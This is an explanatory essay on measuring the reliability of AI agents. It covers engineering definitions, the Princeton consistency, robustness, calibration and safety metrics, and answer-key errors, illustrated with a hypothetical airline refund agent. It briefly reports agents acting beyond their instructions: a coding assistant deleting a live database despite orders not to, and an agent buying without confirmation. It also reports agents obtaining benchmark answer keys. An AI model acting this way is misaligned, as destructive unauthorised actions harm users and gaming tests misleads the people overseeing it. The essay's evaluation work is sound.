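# Reliability of AI systems in real-world use: what it means, how correct answers are established, and why claims are hard to check

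## What a claim of reliability says

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers have long used this definition in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and telephone switching. A reliability claim about an AI system is a forecast of how often the system will do its job properly in the setting where people depend on it.

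Most published figures about AI measure how often a system succeeded on a fixed set of test tasks, which is narrower than reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call average success the dominant measure in tests of AI systems that act on their own. They also cite systems that looked capable in internal assessments but failed in use. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

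Users notice such failures. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its AI assistant Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, during one week of December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). This category included invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking answers. Among people who said unreliable AI hindered good decisions, 79% had experienced the problem themselves.

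The finding has limits. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude also sorted the answers. Respondents named 2.3 worries on average, and unreliability was not the main worry for many who raised it. All respondents were active users. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) ran in November and December 2025, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. Unreliability may therefore be mainly a complaint of people who already use these tools.

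### From model to agent

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters adjusted by training on large amounts of data. A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, checks and users. Some AI systems only answer questions, while others, called agents, take actions through tools over several steps. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

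The example throughout is an invented airline that receives 10,000 refund requests a month and uses an AI agent to decide them. A passenger writes in a chat window. The agent checks the passenger's identity, looks up the booking, compares it with the fare rules and the airline's refund policy, and pays or refuses the refund. No clerk reviews the decision before it takes effect. The model is the language model that reads the passenger's message and chooses the next step. The scaffold passes the message to the model and carries out the database queries and payments the model requests.

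A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them, and accuracy is the share of outputs that the scorer, human or automated, judged correct. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as issuing refunds, changing bookings and processing cancellations. After they set aside tasks with faulty answers, 26 airline tasks remained. They used a single scaffold and warn that another could give quite different results, so their scores describe a model and a scaffold together. An airline that bought the same model and built its own scaffold could not assume it would get the same score.

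How much a failure matters depends on whether someone checks the system's output. A programmer who reads every suggestion from a coding assistant will catch many of its errors, so an assistant that is right nine times in ten can be useful to her. Nobody checks the refund agent's work, so its errors reach the passenger directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan treat reliability as non-negotiable for customer-facing systems of this kind in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the Princeton work. Engineering has a good definition of reliability, but the three researchers complain that the AI industry does not.

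### The engineering definition

*Reliability*, a short NASA primer by Adams, divides the definition into four parts: a probability, the item's intended function, a time and a set of conditions. A complete reliability statement includes all four. In Adams's example, a radio navigation unit in an aircraft has a probability of 0.9991 of operating as its requirements document prescribes for the next 10 hours in flight. Adams criticizes this example because 0.9991 is a point estimate, or single best guess. A fuller statement would add an interval, such as "between 0.899 and 0.983 with 95% confidence" for a best guess of 0.949.

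Under the definition in SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, time can be measured in cycles of operation, miles or landings instead of hours, depending on how the item fails. The natural unit is one turn of the key for a car starter and one request for the refund agent.

An average lifetime cannot replace the full statement of reliability. Adams shows this with two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. Product A fails at a constant rate, so the probability that it survives *t* hours is R(*t*) = e^(−*t*/100). Product B's lifetimes follow a bell curve around 100 hours with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a 10-hour job, A's reliability is e^(−0.1) = 0.905 and B's is 0.988, so A fails almost eight times as often. But for jobs longer than about 121 hours, A is more reliable.

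The same arithmetic shows how accuracy differs from reliability for the refund agent. If the agent decides each request correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten of the next requests right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Its chance of going a month without an error is almost zero. At about 333 requests a day, the airline would need an agent that errs about once in 3,200 requests to have a 90% chance of an error-free day.

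Few airlines would ask for that, since they can usually correct a wrong refund. Where occasional failures are tolerable, engineers tend to state a failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of use. For the refund agent, 95% accuracy means 50 failures per 1,000 requests. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, convert failure intensity into reliability with R = e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure intensity and *t* the amount of use. For Product A above, λ is one failure per 100 hours.

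Musa and Ackerman also explain why software reliability is stated as a probability. A program can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all, and changing a single input bit can make a successful run fail. Testers can still draw inputs at random, in the proportions in which users supply them, and apply statistics to the results. Free text from passengers makes the number of possible inputs larger still.

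### Failure, operational profile and operating conditions

Measuring reliability requires first defining what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and the conditions under which the measurement applies. Rabanser and colleagues say the classical definition of reliability presupposes all three, and they doubt that any of them is yet well defined for AI agents.

A system fails when what it does differs from what it should have done. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, says this happens either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe the job. The refund agent could follow the airline's written policy exactly and still fail if the policy left out a refund that the law grants.

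Adams remarks that one person's success may be another's failure, as a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot shows. The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

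Defining failure also requires deciding whether the steps count or only the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get through in the same way. Musa and Ackerman also count a correct response as a failure if it arrives later than the requirements allow. They recommend sorting failures by severity, since a refund that is two dollars short should not be counted together with a refund paid to a thief.

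An operational profile is the mix of demands that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Musa (1999) illustrates it with a system that handles telephone calls, where one type of answered voice call makes up 0.18 of the traffic, the same type unanswered 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. The refund agent's profile might look like this, with invented error counts beside it:

| Type of request | Requests a month | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
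|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | 4,500 | 45 | 1% |
| The passenger cancelled a refundable ticket | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |
| The passenger wants an exception for a non-refundable ticket | 1,500 | 165 | 11% |
| Partial refund after a delay or downgrade | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Bereavement or serious illness | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The agent is 95% accurate on this mix. A tester who drew equal numbers of requests from the five types would measure 89.6%. If a stormy month doubled the number of requests about cancelled flights, accuracy would rise to about 96% without any change to the agent. Neither average shows the 28% error rate that bereaved passengers face.

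Operating conditions are the circumstances in which a reliability claim holds. For aircraft sensors, the US aviation regulator requires tests at extreme temperatures, in turbulence and under vibration. For the refund agent, the conditions include the languages passengers write in, the version of the refund policy, the version of the model, and whether the booking database responds. Adams says the customer must define these conditions and the reliability engineer must understand them. An airline that buys an agent from a supplier would be the customer, and it knows things the supplier does not, such as how many of its passengers write in Portuguese.

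### Neighbouring terms

People often use "reliability" interchangeably with four other words. Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability as continuity of correct service, which helps tell the five words apart.

Availability is readiness for correct service at a given moment. A booking site that drops out for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time but never runs for a full hour without failure. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, so an agent that often refuses valid refunds is safe but unreliable if a clerk can correct each refusal the next day. Security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised people. An agent may decide every honest request correctly and still reveal a passenger's travel plans to a stranger. Trustworthiness is the widest of the four, and in writing on AI it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and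 privacy. An agent that applied the policy without error but never gave a reason for a refusal would be reliable yet not fully trustworthy.

NIST, the US standards agency, lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Following an international standard, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions.

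### "95% accurate", written out in full

Suppose the airline's supplier advertises the refund agent as "95% accurate". Very different agents could fit that description. The supplier may have measured accuracy on a benchmark or on real requests. It may have counted only wrong grants and refusals as errors. If the agent also skipped the identity check in 300 otherwise correct cases out of 10,000 a month, counting those as errors would lower its accuracy to 92%. If 95% of requests deserved a refund, a program that approved everything would also be 95% accurate, but it would pay out on every invalid claim.

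A claim of reliability depends as much on who judges the answers as on how many errors are counted. If the airline learns of errors only from complaints, it will hear from passengers the agent wrongly refused but rarely from those the agent overpaid.

A complete version of the claim might read as follows:

> Between 1 and 30 November 2026, the refund agent will decide at least 95% of requests correctly. The claim covers requests that passengers make in English through the airline's website, in about the same mix as over the past twelve months. It holds for the current model, scaffold and refund policy, while the booking database is working. A decision is an error if the agent grants a refund that the policy excludes, refuses one that the policy allows, pays the wrong amount, skips the identity check or takes longer than 24 hours. Two refund clerks, who do not see the agent's decision, judge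 a random sample of the month's requests, and a supervisor decides when they disagree. The airline has 95% confidence in this claim, based on a sample from October that clerks judged in the same way.

This claim is too long for an advertisement, and each clause excludes something. It doesn't cover requests made in Spanish or by telephone. Answers are judged against the written policy, so denying a refund that the law requires but the policy omits would not count as an error. When two experienced clerks disagree on a hardship case, the supervisor decides, though another supervisor might have decided differently. If the supplier replaces the model on 15 November, the claim no longer applies, and the airline needs new evidence for the second half of the month.

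## Consistency, robustness and predictability, and how they are measured

The refund agent has one narrow job, so the airline can write out a complete reliability claim for it. Many agents have no such limits. A general assistant may browse the web one minute and edit a spreadsheet the next, and nobody can list in advance what people will ask of it. Rabanser and colleagues, who doubt that the classical definition of reliability yet fits AI agents, propose to measure how agents behave while the theory catches up, using twelve metrics under four headings:

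- Consistency is how far repeated runs of the same task give the same result.
- Robustness is how far performance holds when inputs or surroundings change in ways that should not matter.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence forecasts its success.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how rarely an agent breaks its rules and how mild the consequences are when it does.

### The case for measuring first

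The classical definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, which is hard to reach for an agent, as the example of the skipped identity check showed. A general agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, so its operational profile has no fixed mix of demands over which to average a failure rate. Its operating conditions also drift as the surrounding software, data and users change. Applying the classical formula to an agent therefore requires assuming a single notion of failure, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed environment.

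Rabanser's team wants to keep the formal definition. Software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mathematical models of reliability. The team thinks research on agents is at a similar stage, so measurement and theory should advance together.

Much of this argument does not apply to the refund agent, because the airline's written claim specifies what counts as an error, which mix of requests it covers, and which versions of the model, scaffold and policy it holds for. Some difficulty remains because passengers may change how they write once they learn which phrases get a refund.

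*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each reliability claim a bank makes should cover one deployed agent, with a stated degree of autonomy, field of work, types of action and controls. The claim is false if, for example, the agent keeps working after leaving that field. The claim lapses after a set period, or earlier if the model, tools or access rights change materially. If the agent fails a minimum safety requirement, the bank cannot issue the claim, however good the agent's average performance.

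Hsu's team runs into the Princeton problem with platforms on which bank employees build their own agents. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. Because the tools vary from session to session and the agents change constantly, Hsu and colleagues consider a single claim about a whole platform too broad to mean much. They would certify only an upper limit on what any agent there can do. How well the classical definition fits therefore depends on how narrow the agent's job is.

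Benchmarks do not remove the difficulty for broad agents, because a benchmark that counts 165 tasks equally also assumes a mix of demands that nobody has observed in use. The Princeton metrics are still useful for the refund agent, because a single error rate does not show whether the same passenger would get the same answer tomorrow.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant must browse the web, read files or run code to find a short answer. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right. The study also used the 26 verified τ-bench airline tasks, in which the agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the expected state.

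The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with deliberate technical faults, and with changed data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record of the agent's work for broken rules.

The final paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, and its detailed scores are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard. The final version corrects an error in the consistency formula and removes three ways for agents to get the GAIA answers. Previously, the agent could open a file containing the answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents had found copies of the answer key online. The team also fixed its scaffold, where a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an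 Excel file.

### Consistency

Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy. Agent A always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task in three runs out of five. The airline could find out which tasks A fails and give them to a clerk, but it couldn't do this with B, which could fail any task.

Outcome consistency captures this difference. For each task *t*, let *p*ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. With *T* tasks, the score is

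C = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Agent A has *p* = 1 on six tasks and *p* = 0 on four, so (2*p* − 1)² is 1 on every task and its consistency is 1. Agent B has *p* = 0.6 on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

Two other measures show what the difference means in use. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding in at least one of *k* runs, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all *k*. The table is based on the assumption that each of B's runs has an independent 60% chance of success.

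| | One run | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

B would suit a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works. It would suit the airline badly, because passengers can resubmit refused claims. If the refund agent has an independent 10% chance of approving a certain invalid claim each time, a passenger who submits it seven times has a 52% chance of being paid.

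On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60. An agent would get that score if half of its tasks came out the same way in all five runs, a quarter split four to one and a quarter split three to two.

Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA solved 12.9% of the questions but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, and no other agent scored higher. The outcome consistency of an agent with accuracy *a* also cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Comparisons of consistency are therefore fairest between agents of similar accuracy.

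Measuring over five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If B has a 60% chance of success on every task, all five runs will agree on some tasks by luck, and its expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.04.

The error in the preprint was larger. The old formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs did not all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 on that task. It now scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues first reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75. In the corrected results, the averages over the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the team had also added newer models by then.

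Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's steps are across runs, both in which actions it takes and in their order. Suppose the refund agent checks the passenger's identity, looks up the booking, reads the policy and pays the refund. In another run, it looks up the booking before checking identity. Both runs contain the same actions, so the agent gets a perfect score for its choice of actions. Changing one sequence into the other takes two replacements in four steps, so its score for order is only 0.5. The order matters because in the second run the agent opens the booking before confirming who is asking for the refund.

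Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across models, which chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Resource consistency measures how consistent cost, time and the number of tool calls are between runs. It was low on GAIA, and for most models it fell as the questions got harder. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a spread of roughly half the average.

### Why identical runs differ

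Language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the candidate with the highest score, so identical requests should give identical answers. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the results still varied.

They attribute the remaining variation to the computers that run the models, citing *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group varies with demand, which can change the calculation. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can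 reverse their ranking. An agent's later steps build on the chosen word, so a change early in a task can lead to a different decision.

Hardware may not explain all the variation in the experiment. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the team kept the providers' defaults. GAIA tasks also draw on the live web, which can change between runs. However, agents in commercial use may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, and the results could overstate their reliability, according to the paper.

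### How much the required success rate matters

An agent that looks capable when it has to succeed half the time can look much weaker when it has to succeed almost every time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports its main results, models' "time horizons", at success rates of 50% and 80%. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

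An invented example shows how far apart such horizons can be. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and its odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles. Its odds are one to one at an hour, so they are four to one at 15 minutes, which is an 80% success rate. The model succeeds on 95% of tasks that take about three minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 36 seconds. A company that needs 99% success would learn little from the one-hour figure.

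### Robustness

The robustness metrics compare an agent's accuracy in changed conditions with its accuracy in normal ones:

R = min(accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

If the refund agent is right on 95% of tidy messages and 76% of hurried ones, its robustness to wording is 76 ÷ 95 = 0.80. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent that does better in the changed conditions still scores 1.

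Models differed most in how well they handled changes in wording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, meaning its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, perhaps because an airline task leaves only a few sensible courses of action. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can go to the wrong websites from the start.

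The paraphrases may not all have been equally difficult. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewritten version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

Most models did well when tools failed or data formats changed, but few of the tool faults in the test reached the agent. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection. In the published code, the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls end in a fault that the agent has to handle. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet at least one such fault in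 about 19% of its tasks.

The format changes were also modest, such as new names for data fields and times on a 12-hour clock instead of a 24-hour one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out larger disruptions, such as a redesigned database.

### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent, which could see the full record of its work, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They did this because customers usually cannot see the internal probabilities of the leading models.

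Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Princeton's *Methodology* page describes how the team sorted the results into ten bands of confidence. In each band *b*, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of successes, and then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of results *n*ᵦ in each band, out of *N* in all:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |success rate in band − average confidence in band|

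The calibration score is 1 minus this error. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score combines the two. Each result has a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

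Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

This is the paper's version, in which a higher score is better. Suppose two agents each decide ten refund requests and get eight right. Agent C reports 80% confidence on every request. Agent D reports 90% on the eight it gets right and 40% on the two it gets wrong.

| | Calibration score | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
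| Agent D | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two decisions are wrong. With D, the airline could catch both errors by having a clerk check every decision with confidence below 50%.

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination did not improve steadily. On GAIA it stagnated or fell in some of the newest models, and on τ-bench most models' confidence distinguished solved tasks from failed ones no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, and only Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

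A high Brier score does not prove that the confidence ratings are useful, because accuracy also raises the score. An agent with accuracy *a* that always reported *a* as its confidence would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.5 Flash was 80.8% accurate on τ-bench, so a constant rating of 81% would have scored about 0.84, while its actual ratings scored 0.82. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's ratings scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for a constant rating. The constant is a demanding comparison because nobody knows the agent's accuracy before the test, but an airline could estimate it from past results.

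### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The τ-bench rules require the agent to verify the user's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make no changes without permission and resist pressure to make exceptions to the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model.

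Gemini 3.5 Flash followed rules better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the τ-bench tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule on 14% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.73, for a safety score of 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one on 3% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, for a safety score of 0.99.

The formula can hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of cases with medium severity scores 0.98, and so does one that breaks a rule in 2% of cases with the highest severity. For a related reason, the researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability (the Brier score) and robustness. If they included it, an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe 1% of the time could still score well.

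### Did newer models become more reliable?

Rabanser's team concludes that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists scores for older and newer models on the same tasks, so they can be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash date from spring 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026.

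| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to wording | Calibration score | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
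| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The newer Google models improved on almost everything, giving more accurate answers and better estimates of their overall success rate. But discrimination fell in all four comparisons, which means their confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong.

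Other companies' models had different weak points. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, GAIA, where its accuracy was also lower. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem.

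The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scale. The least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of tasks but still had an overall reliability of 0.69, so the reliability score has little room to rise. One way to allow for this is to measure progress as a share of the distance to a perfect score. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA covered 61% of that distance and reliability covered 38%. On τ-bench, the figures were 53% and 50%. In this model family, reliability clearly lagged accuracy on GAIA's open-ended questions but hardly lagged on τ-bench's airline tasks.

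### Objections

Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as A and B do. An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so one objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models do. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it.

Their own data partly support the objection. Across the 15 agents, the dashboard averages imply a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability, so the more accurate agents were nearly always more reliable. Part of this correlation comes from how the metrics are defined, because accuracy raises the Brier score and limits how low consistency can fall. Accuracy's correlation with outcome consistency alone is only about 0.43. A buyer who knows an agent's accuracy therefore learns little more from the overall score, and the separate metrics are more useful.

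A second objection is that variety is sometimes welcome. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time. An agent that can take several routes to a goal may also cope better with obstacles. Rabanser's team replies that users can omit metrics that do not suit their purpose. The airline would probably want the same request to lead to the same decision but would not mind if the agent worded its explanation differently.

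The evidence is also narrow, because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do and each ran with a single scaffold. A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, notes that neither benchmark covers medicine, law or financial analysis, where standards are higher. The reviewer adds that companies mostly improve reliability through the scaffold, for example with retries and human checks, which the experiment did not vary. Rabanser's team plans to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The experiment also excluded deliberate attacks, so it did not measure how the refund agent would handle attempted fraud.

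The safety scores depend on GPT-4o as the judge, and the same reviewer objects that nobody has established its reliability. The metric also converted the judge's ratings into severity levels leniently. The judge's instructions defined a rating between 6 and 8 out of 10 as "high" and gave the exposure of personal data as an example, but the metric counted that rating as medium, with a weight of 0.5. The decline in violations between older and newer models is more credible than any single severity score, because the same judge assessed all the models.

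Equal weights are another arbitrary choice, as both the paper and the reviewer recognise. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 have almost the same overall reliability (0.78 and 0.79), but Gemini is more consistent (0.72 against 0.61) and GPT-5.5 is more predictable (0.80 against 0.71). An airline that lets the agent decide alone might weight consistency more heavily, while one that has clerks check doubtful cases might favour predictability.

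## Ground truth and the errors in it

Most of the metrics in the Princeton study use a record of whether the agent succeeded on each attempt. On τ-bench, that record depends on whether the booking database ends in the state the benchmark's designers expected. The expected state is the ground truth, the reference for judging an output. A label is such a judgement recorded for one case, and an answer key is the full set of reference answers for a test.

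Ground truth is itself a measurement. Someone has to observe an outcome, write a test, look up a record or form an opinion, and may get it wrong. When the airline compares its agent's decisions with a clerk's, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

### Where right answers come from

The strongest ground truth is an observed outcome, such as whether it rained after a forecast of rain. Outcomes can be easy to record, but they may arrive months late or not at all, and they may not settle the question being asked. The airline's bank can confirm that $180 reached the passenger, but not that the passenger was entitled to it. Few refund cases end in an outcome that settles entitlement, such as a tribunal's ruling.

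A formal check is a rule or program that accepts or rejects an answer automatically, as a test suite does for software. It takes skilled work to write but almost no work to rerun. It gives wrong results when its author tests for something other than what the task requires. A program can confirm from the refund agent's log that the identity check came before the payment, and it can recompute a partial refund from the fare, but it can't decide whether a letter proves a bereavement.

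Authoritative records, such as a booking database or a written policy, are easy to consult because the organisation already keeps them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues list a τ-bench airline agent that paid $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions set the amount at $100, so the written rule is enough to show that the agent was wrong. But records go out of date, and staff make mistakes entering them. The booking record would give the correct answer to most of the airline's 4,500 monthly requests about cancelled flights. But if a member of staff had moved a passenger off a cancelled flight and entered it as a voluntary change, the record would be wrong, and an agent that relied on it would be wrong too.

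When no record shows the correct answer, one expert can judge. At ten minutes each, the airline's 1,500 monthly requests for exceptions would take a clerk 250 hours. Experts also make mistakes, and what they see first can influence them. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of where agents' failures begin, the annotators received three models' analyses of each failed run as reference material. The annotators made the final decisions. The analyses were useful because the coding runs averaged about 120 steps, but they may have biased the annotators' labels towards the models' opinions.

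Several experts who judge separately can catch one another's mistakes, but they cost several times as much as one. A panel's consensus ranks below a single expert's judgement here only because people tend to convene panels for questions that are open to dispute. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes graders who spent two days at Harvard reviewing proofs written by AI, though reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, and some proofs were borderline. The airline might reserve a panel for its 500 monthly requests about bereavement and illness, though qualified clerks may still disagree about them.

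The weakest source of ground truth is the user's preference, such as a rating at the end of a chat. Ratings cost almost nothing to collect in large numbers, but people can prefer a wrong answer. A passenger will probably rate a refund paid in error higher than a correct refusal. The airline could use ratings to learn whether the agent explains itself clearly, but not whether it decides correctly.

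### How a faulty key distorts a score

Suppose each request has two possible answers, grant or refuse. The agent is right with probability *a*, and the key is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the agent. The scorer marks the agent correct in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong and so give the same wrong answer, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Together:

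measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

| True accuracy | Measured, 1% of key wrong | Measured, 5% of key wrong | Measured, 10% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 98% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Errors in the answer key lower the scores of good systems the most. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%, the same figure the airline's supplier advertised. These errors also make good agents harder to tell apart. An agent with a true error rate of 2% fails twice as often as one with 1%, but their measured error rates would be 6.8% and 5.9%.

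Someone who knows *e* can reverse the calculation:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

A measured accuracy of 93% implies a true accuracy of 97.8% if 5% of the answer key is wrong, and 95.7% if 3% is wrong. The agent's true error rate is therefore 2.2% or 4.3%, depending on the key's error rate, which few test reports include.

Many tasks have more than two possible answers. If the agent must name an amount, for example, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key by accident, so the term (1 − *a*)*e* is close to zero and measured accuracy is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

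### When the system and the key make the same mistakes

Independence is often a poor assumption. Let *s* be the agent's error rate, *e* the key's, and *b* the share of cases in which both are wrong. With two possible answers:

measured accuracy = 1 − *s* − *e* + 2*b*

If the errors are independent, *b* equals *s* × *e* and the result is the same as before. Suppose the agent and the key are each wrong on 5% of requests. The agent's true accuracy is then 95%, but it scores 90.5% if the errors are independent, 90% if they never coincide and 100% if they always do. A score exceeds the true accuracy whenever the agent repeats more than half of the key's mistakes. An agent that scores 97% against a key with 5% errors must repeat some of those errors, unless sampling luck raised its score.

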